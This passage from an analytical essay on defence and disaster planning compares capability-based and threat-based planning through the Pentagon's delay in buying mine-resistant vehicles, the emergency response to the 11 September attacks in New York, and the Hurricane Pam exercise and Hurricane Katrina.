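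A remedy also existed in the mine-resistant vehicle, whose V-shaped armoured hull directs a blast from below away from the people inside. In Iraq, marines were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in one than in an armoured Humvee. Manufacturers in other countries had been improving such designs for years, but the Pentagon had set no requirement for a fleet of them and had not bought them in large numbers.

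On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles through an urgent procedure meant to be faster than normal purchasing, and gave the request the highest priority. In June the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Marine Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured model already in production. He later said he had not meant to rule out the mine-resistant vehicles, but the staff handling the request apparently took his decision as the answer and stopped work in August. The council that could have approved the purchase never considered the request, and an information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006.

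There was a case for the armoured Humvee in 2005, when most attacks came from the side. The general who had signed the request for new vehicles later said the Humvee met the threat at the time. He also said he had expected the new vehicles within two to five years. The Inspector General noted that this was hard to reconcile with a document marked urgent. Military officials argued afterwards that no company could have supplied so many vehicles quickly. A Marine purchasing office had already found nine potential suppliers, but nobody placed a large order, which would have shown how fast they could deliver. In the summer of 2006, insurgents increased their attacks from underneath, where the armoured Humvee was weak.

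By then the Pentagon had opened another urgent channel, run by the Joint Staff, for needs that commanders had to meet within days, weeks or months. The American commander in western Iraq used it to request 185 mine-resistant vehicles in May 2006 and 1,000 more in July. These requests led to a programme for all the services. In May 2007 the Secretary of Defense made it the department's top purchasing priority, and by November 2008 the programme had shipped 12,073 vehicles.

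The vehicles therefore came through a special channel rather than the regular capability-based process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. But a special channel was not enough, since the first request had also gone through one. In 2005 the marines had an urgent procedure, a working design and evidence of the need, but no one was both obliged and able to decide on the request.

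Capability-based planning does not deserve most of the blame for this. Threat-based planners had neglected the danger from mines through Vietnam, the Gulf War and Somalia, and the new approach was only 18 months old when the Iraq war began. Davis's method could have identified the gap if someone had tested whether the force could move supplies through hostile country for several years. But the method depends on the list of missions planners start with, and that list did not include this one.

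The Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reached a similar view after studying military surprises of the past century. It found that officials had usually received some warning, and that the larger failure was in choosing which dangers to act on. Planners can imagine hundreds of threats but can't afford to prepare for them all. The panel recommended a permanent office to get new equipment to troops quickly, which would give the Pentagon a general capacity to correct its mistakes.

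### What the critics said

In USNI News in 2015, Colonel Michael Pietrucha made perhaps the harshest case against capability-based planning. He argued that planners cannot plan against an enemy with no geography, allies or aims. A short-range stealth fighter looks valuable in the abstract, and would have been in Europe in 1990, where NATO had plenty of airfields. In a war with China, he thought, Okinawa would be the only workable base for such aircraft, and Chinese missiles could destroy it, so range and payload matter more than stealth in the Pacific.

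This is a good objection to the wording of the 2001 review, but a weaker one to Davis's method, in which distance and the loss of bases are among the first things a planner would vary.

Pietrucha preferred the Army's approach of 1981, when it wrote a doctrine for defeating Soviet forces in central Europe. He noted that this doctrine produced the force that won the Gulf War ten years later. The example shows that planning for a specific enemy can create forces that are useful elsewhere, as Britain found in 1982, but the Army still fought a different enemy from the one it had planned for. Pietrucha wanted the Pentagon to plan mainly against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, yet by his own account every major American war from the Second World War to Afghanistan began with a surprise.

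Other critics thought that the approach gave the services an excuse to buy what they already wanted. Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defense, translated the term as not knowing who the enemy was but wanting "really big weapons programs, anyway". Johnson explains that if planners assume an opponent who will have the best of every technology in twenty years, no American weapon is ever good enough, and each improvement becomes an argument for the next. Without a specific enemy and location, planners also can't say what would be enough, so they can only ask for longer range and more weapons. A missile with a range of 1,000 miles, for example, could hit Moscow from NATO territory, which might alarm the Russians, but it couldn't reach China from Guam.

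The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan led critics to complain that capability-based planning had no priorities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) reports that supporters of the ground forces accused Rumsfeld of neglecting soldiers in the wars they were fighting in favour of high-technology systems such as the F-22. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared this to buying flood insurance while the house is on fire. The critics were describing a Pentagon that had adopted capability-based planning's approach to uncertainty but neglected Davis's last step, which is to set priorities. On his invented scorecard, the F-22 squadron ranked well below cheaper options.

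The Pentagon kept sizing its forces by the number of wars they should be able to fight, which weakens the complaint that there was no clear benchmark. Hoffman sets out the standards that successive reviews used.

| Review | What the armed forces had to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Defeat two regional enemies at nearly the same time |
| 2001 | Swiftly defeat two enemies, one of them decisively |
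| 2006 | Win two conventional wars, or one conventional and one irregular |
| 2014 | Defeat one regional enemy and frustrate or punish a second |
| 2018 | Defeat one great power and deter a second enemy from taking advantage |

A benchmark such as the two-war standard of the 1990s lets Congress ask whether the forces are large enough. It is much less useful for deciding what kind of forces are needed, and the two-war standard did not lead to the purchase of mine-resistant vehicles.

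Air & Space Forces Magazine, which the Air & Space Forces Association publishes, defended Rumsfeld's approach in the same editorial. It noted that nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's 1989 confirmation hearing for Secretary of Defense, yet the United States was soon at war with it. American forces won with weapons such as the F-117 stealth fighter, from programmes that one of Cheney's predecessors had started in the 1970s. The magazine also listed surprises that threat-based planning had missed, including the Gulf War, Kosovo and 11 September. Two of its other examples, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban, do not support the argument because they came after the Pentagon had changed its approach. The magazine concluded that planners should combine the threat-based and capability-based approaches.

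### Whether the dispute is real

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, replied to the critics in 2017. CSIS's *Bad Idea* describes the dispute as largely false, because both approaches assess threats and differ only in how many they consider. Nobody still wanted to plan for just two wars, and nobody had seriously proposed ignoring real enemies. CSIS partly blamed the 2001 review for describing capability-based planning very badly. It thought the useful question was how to divide money between gaps that officials can already see and needs that might appear later. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) had likewise attributed the main fault of 1990s planning to reliance on single scenarios rather than to attention to threats.

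CSIS is right about the theory. Davis's list contained named countries, and a careful threat-based planner would also consider more than one way China might attack Taiwan. CSIS's reply is less convincing as a defence of what the Pentagon did, since critics such as Burke were complaining about how officials had used the idea to justify purchases, and a better definition would not have stopped officials from doing so.

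Evidence also suggests that the Pentagon never fully adopted the method. In 2002 Davis wrote that the department had learned to list many kinds of war but had made little progress in varying the assumptions within each. *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019), a RAND study for the Army, found much the same problem. Planners still tended to settle on one approved version of a scenario and one approved way to fight it, and they were slow to respond when conditions changed, as they had in Europe. The study recommended a small team that would constantly produce rough alternative scenarios, so that senior officials could pick some for closer study. It also concluded that any workable process has to consider threats, capabilities and available resources together.

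### The return to named adversaries

The Pentagon began moving back towards planning against particular enemies before 2018. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld, wanted to spend money on "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries", and his staff relied heavily on scenarios about specific countries in the review they began in 2009. The 2018 National Defense Strategy went further and planned around a war with a great power, meaning China or Russia. The armed forces were to deter aggression in three regions in peacetime and, in wartime, to defeat one great power while deterring a second enemy from taking advantage.

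According to Hoffman, officials judged that existing forces could deter a second war for the next few years, so they accepted that risk and put the money into new technology they would need later. The Biden administration's 2022 strategy kept this logic and made China the main standard for measuring American forces. Critics of both strategies argued that a force sized for one large war would invite a second enemy to attack during the first. Hoffman answers that the Soviet Union did not move in Europe while the United States was fighting in Korea and Vietnam. These two cases offer some reassurance, but they are a small sample.

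Johnson approved of the change of direction in 2022 and wanted it to go further. He thought capability-based planning had been necessary while the United States had no powerful enemy, but had lasted too long. He concluded from the war in Ukraine that two armies could keep fighting through enormous losses, which a comparison of their equipment would not have predicted. He also doubted that small stocks of expensive precision weapons could replace large quantities of ordinary ammunition in a long war. Hoffman reports that in war games set in the Taiwan Strait, the United States was likely to run out of its most important precision munitions in less than a week.

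Hoffman, a retired Pentagon official, wrote his 2025 article to influence the strategy that the Trump administration had to produce by early 2026. He proposed that the Pentagon stop using a number of wars as its yardstick and rank its missions instead:

1. defend the United States itself
2. deter aggression in Asia, with allies
3. maintain a modern nuclear deterrent
4. conduct unconventional warfare, including counterterrorism
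5. deter aggression in Europe, with allies
6. improve security in space

His main reason was money. Interest on the national debt had overtaken defence spending, and he doubted that Congress would pay for a force able to fight two large wars. If officials demanded one anyway, he expected it to have perhaps 70 per cent of the people and modern equipment it needed, and it might lose both wars. Sizing the force by the number of wars also leaves out work such as protecting ports and power supplies at home, which an enemy could attack to delay American forces heading overseas.

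Hoffman's proposal draws on both sides of the older dispute. Like Davis, he starts from missions, but he ties two of them to particular regions and ranks all six, which answers the complaint about priorities. He doesn't say how well the armed forces must perform one mission before money should go to the next. Planners would still need something like Davis's tests to find out, for example, how many missiles would deter an attack on Taiwan under less favourable assumptions.

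Hoffman also kept Europe on the list partly as a hedge. A force designed only to defend Taiwan would consist largely of ships, aircraft and missiles, and might be unsuited to a crisis elsewhere. Preparing for a land war alongside NATO would preserve tanks and anti-tank weapons that a Pacific plan might cut. One reason he gave for keeping them was the United States' poor record of predicting where its next war would be.

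## New York on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen days before the date on the Pentagon's review, hijackers flew two airliners into the twin towers of the World Trade Center. The South Tower collapsed at 9.59 a.m. and the North Tower at 10.28, 102 minutes after the first aircraft struck. Lawson and Vettori (2005), in *Emergency Response Operations*, count 2,749 deaths, about 421 of them emergency responders. New York had more reason than most American cities to prepare for terrorism, because terrorists had bombed the same buildings eight years earlier.

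### What the city had prepared

In February 1993 terrorists set off a 1,500-pound bomb in a van beneath the towers, killing six people and injuring about 1,000. *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes what went wrong afterwards. The power failed, smoke filled the unlit stairwells, and firefighters' radios could not transmit through so many floors of steel and concrete. The evacuation took more than four hours.

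The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which had built the complex, spent an initial $100 million on improvements. According to the Commission's *Staff Statement 13*, the agency put battery-powered lighting and glow-in-the-dark signs in the stairwells and installed a *repeater*, a device that picks up weak radio signals and resends them more strongly. It also appointed fire safety directors, chose office workers on each floor as wardens, and held fire drills at least twice a year.

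In 1996 Mayor Rudolph Giuliani created the Office of Emergency Management. Its staff monitored the emergency services' radio channels, planned multi-agency exercises, and ran an emergency operations centre on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, just north of the towers. *New York City Office of Emergency Management Response to 911* (Rotanz, 2002), by the office's deputy director for planning, describes a room with places for 70 to 75 agencies, which the city also used during big public events such as New Year's Eve. The centre had no backup site, and some people had questioned putting it so high up and next to a known terrorist target.

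In 2002 Rotanz's division was still writing an all-hazards plan, so on the day of the attack the city seems to have had an all-hazards organisation but no finished plan. A directive on decision authority, which Giuliani had updated in July 2001, named an agency to command in each type of emergency and made the Office of Emergency Management the coordinator at the scene. The 9/11 Commission found that the police and fire departments each still regarded themselves as independent.

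City officials had expected more terrorism, but not by this method or on this scale. One of the first fire chiefs to arrive told the 9/11 Commission that a second aircraft was "beyond our consciousness". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that investigated the collapses, interviewed 116 people, most of them firefighters and police officers. Lawson (2005) reports in *Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster* that none of them had thought the towers would collapse completely.

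### Evacuating the towers

The table sets the main changes made after 1993 against what the 9/11 Commission found about their use.

| Change after 1993 | What happened on 11 September |
|---|---|
| Stairwell lighting and luminous markings | Most stairwells stayed lit below the damaged floors, and some survivors said the glow strips saved them |
| Wardens and fire drills | Some tenants followed what they had learned, but no drill had taken them into the stairwells |
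| New alarm system and command desks in the lobbies | The crashes damaged building systems, and many people could not hear announcements |
| Radio repeater for firefighters | Chiefs in the North Tower thought it had failed and did without it |
| Emergency operations centre | Staff left at about 9.30, before any other agency's representative had arrived |

Most people who could reach a usable staircase got out. The Commission established where 2,052 of the dead civilians worked, and only 110 worked below the floors the aircraft hit. Most of those who could walk down left in under an hour, compared with more than four hours in 1993.

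The comparison with 1993 probably overstates what the changes achieved. In 1993 smoke rose from a bomb in the basement, whereas in 2001 the fires were above most of the people escaping. The 1993 bomb also exploded just after noon, while the first aircraft struck at 8.46 a.m., when between 16,400 and 18,800 civilians were in a complex where up to 50,000 worked. The survivors' own accounts are better evidence. EHS Today's *1993 WTC Bombing Probably Saved Lives on 9/11* (2004) reports that Columbia University researchers who studied the evacuation also gave some of the credit to better plans, signs and stairwell lighting.

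A bomb had prompted these changes, but the most useful ones would have helped people leave the building for any reason. Emergency lights work just as well in an ordinary power cut. Equipment that depended on wiring or software running through the building worked less well because the aircraft damaged those systems. At about 9.30, for example, security staff tried to unlock all the doors by computer, including those to the roofs, but the command failed because the software was damaged.

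Some people had also wrongly learned to expect rescue from the roof, because police helicopters had lifted a few people off the roofs in 1993. The Port Authority never planned for roof rescues and kept the roof doors locked, but it did not tell tenants either fact during drills. In the South Tower, people above the fire lost time climbing towards the roof while one staircase down was passable, at least at first. The Port Authority had no procedure for rescuing anyone trapped above a fire.

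The emergency telephone service's plan for fires in tall buildings did harm that day. Its operators normally told callers to stay low and wait for rescue, which is sensible advice in most such fires. Fire chiefs had ordered the evacuation of both towers by 8.57, but nobody told the operators, and for the next hour many kept telling callers to stay where they were.

### Radios, police and firefighters

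Communication and coordination are response-generated demands, so the city could have prepared for them without foreseeing the attack. The repeater was part of its attempt to do so. The Port Authority recommended leaving the repeater on permanently. The Fire Department worried that this would interfere with its other work nearby and asked to turn the repeater on only when needed, using two buttons on a console in each lobby.

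At 8.54 somebody in the North Tower pressed one of the radio repeater's two buttons, but the second was never pressed. When chiefs tested the repeater from the lobby at 9.05, it seemed not to work, so they used an ordinary channel instead. It was in fact working for portable radios, and a few firefighters in the South Tower talked over it without trouble for about 15 minutes.

Too many people were trying to speak at once on the ordinary channel. NIST found that the emergency services' radio traffic rose to about five times its normal level after the first impact, then settled at about three times. Lawson reports that between a third and a half of messages sent during this heavy traffic were incomplete or impossible to understand. The Fire Department had bought new portable radios in 1999, but after the attack McKinsey consultants were still urging it to finish testing them, according to Fire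 Engineering's *Excerpted recommendations from the McKinsey report*.

The consequences were worst after the South Tower fell. Within a minute, a chief leaving the North Tower lobby ordered every firefighter out of the building. Some never heard him, because their radios failed, the channel was full, they were on another channel, or they had come in off duty without a radio. Most of the orders did not mention that the other tower had collapsed, and some firefighters who heard them were in no hurry to leave. The police Emergency Service Unit, which carries out specialised rescues, did better. The officer in charge had seen the collapse and told his teams, and those in the North Tower heard him clearly. The 9/11 Commission credited the unit's stronger radios, its small numbers and everyone being on the right channel. It also thought the police in general coped better because they were used to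 mobilising thousands of officers for crowd control.

The police and fire departments barely worked together inside the towers. When the first police rescue team tried to report to the fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby, the chiefs turned it away, and staff from the Office of Emergency Management did not intervene. In the South Tower, one of the office's field officers made sure that the police team and the fire chief agreed on a plan. Police helicopters were circling overhead, but the fire chiefs received none of their reports. The Fire Department had a communications van that could receive the helicopters' channel, but it was being repaired that morning, and the spare van could not receive it.

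The Commission's evidence that the departments could not share information is much stronger than any evidence about how many firefighters would have lived if they had. No helicopter pilot predicted a collapse before the first tower fell. A report of that collapse from a fireboat went out at once on the Fire Department's own dispatch channel, but it did not reach the chiefs at the scene. The Commission thought there were too many variables to quantify the harm, and concluded that poor coordination between departments had not hindered the evacuation of civilians.

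A third hijacked aircraft hit the Pentagon at 9.37, and the response there went better. Fire and police departments around Washington had trained together and used a common command system, and the Arlington County fire department took charge within four minutes. At 9.55 the commander pulled everyone back from the damaged section, and part of it collapsed two minutes later without injuring any responders. The better response is some evidence for joint training, but the Pentagon was a far easier site, with one fire close to the ground and no other buildings near it. Even there, radio channels were overloaded and crews turned up without being asked.

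### From 7 World Trade Center to Pier 92

Staff at the Office of Emergency Management began calling other agencies to the operations centre within two minutes of the first impact. They stayed after the second impact, although all the civilians had left the building. At about 9.30 a Secret Service agent warned that more airliners were missing, and a senior official ordered everyone out. The building collapsed late that afternoon.

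The staff regrouped at police headquarters and then worked from the police academy for two or three days while they looked for somewhere larger. They chose Pier 92, a passenger terminal on the Hudson River, because they had already arranged to use it on 12 September for an exercise called TriPOD. The office had planned to practise handing out medicine after a biological attack, together with the federal Justice Department and others. Rotanz and his colleagues were preparing for the exercise in the operations centre when the first aircraft hit.

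The exercise required a large open floor where staff could receive crowds, sort them and send them on, and an operations centre needs much the same kind of space. Giuliani later testified that the equipment for the exercise was already at the pier, and that within three days the city had a centre there more than twice the size of the one it had lost. However, staff had to wait about a month for a new watch room where they could monitor the radio channels.

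The timing of the exercise was lucky. If the attacks had come a week later, the exercise would have been over and its equipment might have been gone, though the pier would still have been there and the planners would have known how to use it.

The new centre had to be large. By 20 September, 140 agencies had sent representatives, about twice as many as the old one could hold, and at the busiest times more than 1,000 people were in the building. Many had never worked in an operations centre. Queues of 30 or 40 people formed to ask Rotanz and his colleagues how to log on or request supplies. Somebody gave him a counter to count the questions, and it had passed 1,700 by two in the afternoon. His own office had about 60 people, and only a dozen or so of them were planners there to run the centre day and night. State officials, and emergency managers whom FEMA brought in from around the country,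 made up the shortfall, which gave the city surge capacity without having to employ the extra staff all year.

That autumn, staff at the pier also handled an airliner crash in Queens, a small earthquake, a hurricane that passed out to sea, and letters containing anthrax, the kind of attack that the exercise had been meant to prepare for. The host who introduced Rotanz in 2002 said the city used the disease monitoring and medicine distribution that Rotanz's division had already set up. Preparing for one threat therefore helped the city respond to both the unrelated attack of 11 September and the anthrax letters. The city finally held the exercise in May 2002, again at Pier 92, with more than 600 volunteers playing patients and a target of treating about 1,000 people an hour. The New York City Office of Emergency Management (2002) said that officials would also study whether the same arrangement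 could serve in other large emergencies.

Kendra and Wachtendorf, two social scientists from Quarantelli's Disaster Research Center, reached New York that September and watched the emergency operations centre's staff at work. They returned for more research about a year later, according to the University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk*. They distinguish between the operations centre as a building and as an organisation. The attack destroyed the building, with its screens and telephones, but the staff survived, knew their counterparts in other agencies and carried on in the same roles elsewhere. In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf call planning and preparedness the backbone of a disaster response. They treat creativity as a process by which organisations adapt, not merely as an individual talent.

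*Strength of a City*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, takes a similar view and adds that management of the response continued uninterrupted through the worst of the crisis. This fairly describes the weeks at Pier 92, but not the first morning. The 9/11 Commission found that the operations centre had not helped agencies share information even before its staff left. An organisation that survives the loss of its building can still be out of action during the hours when people trapped in a fire most need help.

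### The evacuation by boat

While the towers burned, people fled in every direction, and those who ran south were soon trapped at the water's edge. Ferries, tugs, yachts and sightseeing boats began to pick them up. The city had no plan for this evacuation. The Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10.45 a.m., but Mulvaney, writing for History.com, says that boats had already been working for nearly two hours.

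Estimates of how many people they moved vary widely.

| Source | People moved | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Powers and Daily | 300,000 to 1,000,000 | |
| Spilman | 300,000 to 500,000 | About 10 hours |
| University of Delaware | 500,000 | Nine hours, hundreds of boat operators |
| Mulvaney | Nearly 500,000 | At least 150 vessels and roughly 800 mariners |

The widest range of estimates comes from Powers and Daily (2010), in *Community Behavior and Response to Disaster*. Spilman's estimate appears in a review of *American Dunkirk*, Kendra and Wachtendorf's book on the evacuation. The spread suggests that nobody kept a full count. If 150 vessels moved half a million people in the nine hours that the University of Delaware gives, each carried an average of about 370 passengers an hour. A large ferry could carry that many but a tug could not, so either ferries carried most of the passengers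 or there were many more than 150 boats. Moving a million people would have required about 740 passengers an hour per vessel, which makes the lower estimates easier to believe.

Kendra and Wachtendorf wanted to know how people who had often never worked together managed to organise themselves while orders and information kept changing. Wachtendorf called the evacuation "totally unplanned but remarkably effective". Its effectiveness is hard to dispute, but "totally unplanned" needs some qualification. Nobody had planned the operation, but the crews already knew how to do most of what it required. Ferry captains, for example, load crowds and cross the harbour every working day. In their book, the two researchers describe people using ordinary skills in extraordinary conditions, according to Delaware Public Media's *Disaster management* (2016).

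This is good evidence that improvisation can achieve a great deal, but it comes from studying a success. Firefighters also improvised that morning, with worse results. By 9.15 far more were at the towers or on their way than the chiefs had asked for. Some crews set out without orders, and many off-duty firefighters came on their own, some after being told not to. The chiefs tried to track everyone on magnetic boards but could not. At 9.30 crews were gathering in an undamaged hotel while the chief in the South Tower still had too few.

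The difference probably lies in how much each group needed to know. A captain could see the crowd on the seawall, fill the boat and take it across the river, and one boat's mistake did little harm to the others. Firefighters on a staircase could not see which floors were burning or that the other tower had collapsed, and depended on someone outside to tell them. When more people came to help unasked, the boat evacuation grew, but in the towers they crowded the radio channel further and put more lives at risk.

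The boats also differ from the merchant ships used in the Falklands War, because Britain had contingency plans for using those ships. New York's ferries were in the harbour because commuters paid to use them, and a planner who listed only what the city owned would have left them out.

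## Hurricane Katrina and American disaster planning from 2003 to 2026

In 2003, two years after the attacks on New York, President George W. Bush ordered the new Department of Homeland Security to write a national preparedness goal for all hazards. The department had absorbed FEMA earlier that year. States and cities had to comply with the goal to qualify for federal preparedness money (Alexander, Carrington and colleagues, *National Preparedness*, 2009). The department adopted the Pentagon's new term, capability-based planning, but unlike Davis, its planners began with 15 events whose details they had mostly fixed.

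### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

The 15 National Planning Scenarios described disasters large enough to stretch the whole country's ability to respond. Planners used them to draw up a Universal Task List of the jobs that people might have to do. They then used the tasks to derive a Target Capabilities List, which set out what each level of government should be able to do and how well. A departmental chart, *HSPD-8* (2005), shows the three steps.

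An anthrax attack and a plague attack, for example, would both require handing out antibiotics across a city. That task becomes a capability when a city can do it for a given number of people within a given time, and the city could also use that capability in a natural epidemic. The list covered 36 areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System*.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* lists eight biological or chemical attacks, two with nuclear or radiological weapons, one bombing and one cyber attack. The three natural disasters were an influenza pandemic, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in a major city, and a slow-moving Category 5 hurricane (the strongest class) hitting a large East Coast city.

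Expected harm does not explain these proportions. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) lists 87,000 projected deaths for the pandemic but only 13,000 deaths and injuries combined for the anthrax attack. The imbalance probably mattered little for shared tasks such as communication, which would have been on the list whichever scenarios the planners chose. It mattered more for funding, because most federal preparedness grants had to have a terrorism purpose, though states could also use what they bought in natural disasters. Dual use in the 1970s had worked the same way, with nuclear war as the required purpose.

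City planners complained that "one size does not fit all", as Goss reports in *Building a Contingency Menu* (2005). The scenarios came with set tasks and agency roles that cities with different buildings, resources and weak points could not easily change. Goss himself objected that planning from scenarios produces plans only for the scenarios chosen. He described the Pentagon's 2002 "Nine Scenarios" exercises, in which participants spent so long disagreeing about what might happen that they made little progress on what to do. Goss was writing about terrorism in June 2005, two months before Hurricane Katrina.

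### The Hurricane Pam exercise

Louisiana began asking for a hurricane plan before the national scenarios existed. New Orleans lies largely below sea level behind levees, and in 1998 Hurricane Georges narrowly missed it. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a hearing record, describes what followed. The state asked FEMA for help in August 2000. FEMA hired a contractor a year later, but the attacks of 11 September delayed the work, and in January 2002 FEMA told the state it had no more money for the project. In November 2003 state officials briefed a representative of the president's homeland security advisers, who was astonished that no plan existed. FEMA found the money in March 2004.

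A new contractor, Innovative Emergency Management, had 53 days to prepare an exercise before the worst months of the hurricane season. About 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge from 16 to 23 July 2004. The Sun Journal (2005) put the cost of the project at $1 million.

Their imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, was a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane with winds of 120 miles an hour and 20 inches of rain. In the scenario, water poured over the levees and stood 10 to 20 feet deep in New Orleans. The organisers chose a storm below the top categories to show that even this would be catastrophic. *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, by the contractor's president (Beriwal, 2006), gives the projected death toll as 61,290. At the hearing, one senator put it at 60,000 and another at 67,000.

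Officials normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but at Baton Rouge they used the exercise to write the plan. Each group took one topic, such as search and rescue or shelter, received estimates of the damage, and drafted a response. Sean Fontenot, who had been in charge of planning for the state, objected at first. He changed his mind because the people who would carry out the plan were writing it, and he thought a plan that was 70 per cent complete would count as a success.

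The shelter group's planning was specific. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) reports that the group expected to need about 1,000 shelters for 100 days. It identified 784 and found that the state could supply the shelters from its own resources for only the first three to five days.

The officials never finished their draft plans. Because FEMA had reduced the budget, the state largely left out evacuation before the storm and the possibility that the levees would break instead of overflowing. Organisers postponed a follow-up session planned for September 2004, then held smaller workshops that November and in July and August 2005. The last one ended on 24 August, and Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August. By then, nobody had trained with the drafts, and several subjects had not yet had a workshop, including command, communications, security and feeding people. The officials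 had started with tasks that the hurricane itself would create, such as rescue and medical care, and had put off several that arise in every large response.

### How close the scenario came

Beriwal compared the projections with what officials had reported about Katrina by January 2006.

| | Projected for Pam | Reported for Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet of water, levees overtopped | Up to 20 feet in some areas, levees breached |
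| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Buildings | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with more than 3,000 people missing |

The Hurricane Pam exercise had given planners an unusually good scenario for Katrina. Two days before landfall, a FEMA briefing warned that Katrina's effects would exceed those projected in the exercise.

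Beriwal attributes Katrina's far lower death toll to the evacuation, which she links to accurate forecasts, heavy media coverage and officials' memory of Pam. Evacuation can account for only part of the difference. If deaths had been proportional to the number of people who stayed behind, an evacuation of 80 to 90 per cent would have reduced Pam's toll to between roughly 10,000 and 19,000. Katrina's centre passed about 15 miles east of the city, and Pam would have built up a higher surge because it moved more slowly. Pam's projected toll may also have been too high.

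The surprise was partly due to timing. Katrina arrived while the plan was still a set of drafts, and on a weekend at the end of the month, when people on fixed incomes had little money left for petrol or a hotel.

### Which preparations people used

Rescuers used an idea from the exercise that participants had named the "lily pad". Boat and helicopter crews took people to the nearest high ground and went back for more, while other teams moved the survivors towards medical care. State health officials set up two of the three medical staging areas proposed in the drafts, both at universities outside the city. The New Orleans airport served as another. The Louisiana National Guard applied lessons from the workshops about where to gather and hand out food and water.

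Beriwal passed on a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75 per cent of the drafts to some degree. Her company had led the project, so she had reason to be generous. The Senate committee was more cautious in the *Overview* of findings from its final report, crediting a few officials with using the drafts successfully on their own initiative but concluding that many of the exercise's warnings went unheeded.

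Some of the best work in the response drew little on the Hurricane Pam exercise. The Coast Guard, which trains for rescue in all kinds of disaster, saved more than 33,000 people. States lent each other staff through a standing agreement, the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. Within two weeks, 50,000 National Guard troops had arrived from 49 states and four territories, the largest such deployment in American history. All these responders could help without a plan specific to New Orleans. However, the National Guard's commanders did not coordinate with the military headquarters in charge of the regular forces.

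### The people without cars

Officials believed that about 100,000 people in New Orleans had no way to leave on their own. The city's plan stated an intention to help them but contained no arrangements for doing so. Louisiana was supposed to provide transport if the city could not. After Pam, the state had reorganised its emergency plan to match the federal one. Transport was the only function that changed hands, moving from the National Guard to the transportation department. The department's secretary accepted the responsibility, but the department did nothing to prepare for it.

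The mayor did not order everyone to leave until 19 hours before landfall, although the House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) found that he and the governor had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall. Many who stayed went to the Superdome, a sports stadium, or the convention centre, where they waited for days in dreadful conditions.

Better general capacity alone would not have solved this problem. Somebody had to do the threat-specific work of counting the city's residents without cars, finding buses and drivers for them, and deciding where the buses would go. The state had largely dropped this subject from Pam when FEMA cut the budget.

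### Supplies, communications and authority

FEMA often did not know where its food, water and ice were because it could not track its shipments. State and federal officials used incompatible electronic systems, so staff had to transfer requests for help between them by hand. Agencies had signed too few contracts in advance and bought in haste. The July workshop had covered the distribution of supplies, but a month was not long enough to give FEMA a tracking system or more trained buyers. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had repeatedly told White House officials that the agency lacked the money and people for a catastrophe, according to an appendix to the Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*. Brown lost his job over the storm and had a reason to blame a lack of resources, but both committees also found that the agency had too few capable staff.

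Katrina knocked out much of the communications equipment, whereas in New York in 2001 the radio channels had been overloaded. The House Select Bipartisan Committee concluded that this loss did more harm than any other communications problem, because commanders could not learn what was happening or give orders. Even some responders who had prepared for the loss of their normal systems had trouble. The day after landfall, officials in Washington had many reports of catastrophic flooding but were struggling to establish how much of New Orleans was under water.

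It was unclear in several places who had the authority to make decisions. Under American disaster law, a city normally asks its state for help, and the state then asks the federal government. This works for most disasters, but officials who have lost their telephones and offices cannot easily list what they need. The National Response Plan, which governed the federal effort, included a Catastrophic Incident Annex under which federal agencies were to send help without waiting for requests. Unlike a hazard annex, it applied to any disaster that was large enough. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, never invoked it, and federal agencies shifted gradually, over several days, to sending help without being asked.

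Both committees thought he should have invoked the annex, though the House committee added that the annex, as written, would have delayed the arrival of regular troops. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice had not settled which of them would lead federal law enforcement, and they argued about it while the city needed police. Several agencies disagreed about who was responsible for repairing the levees, and no relevant agency had a plan for a breach.

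The House committee accused officials of "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans" instead of building capacities they could expand as needed. Pam closely resembled Katrina, but it had produced only draft plans, and the plans in force were written for an ordinary disaster in which local officials could still report conditions and ask for help. A more accurate scenario would have added little to what officials already knew. They lacked buses, working communications, enough trained staff and someone willing to use the emergency powers early. In New York, where almost nobody had imagined the attack, the emergency managers rebuilt their operations centre within three days. In these two cases, accurate foresight seems to have mattered less than having the means to respond, though the flood covered a whole region and the attack only a few blocks.

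### Core capabilities and THIRA

Congress responded in 2006 by making FEMA responsible for a national preparedness system and requiring states that received federal money to report their capabilities, goals and gaps. In March 2011 President Barack Obama replaced the 2003 directive with Presidential Policy Directive 8. Under it, a shorter list of "core capabilities", such as mass care and operational communications, replaced the Target Capabilities List. Communities now choose their own scenarios through a process called the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA).

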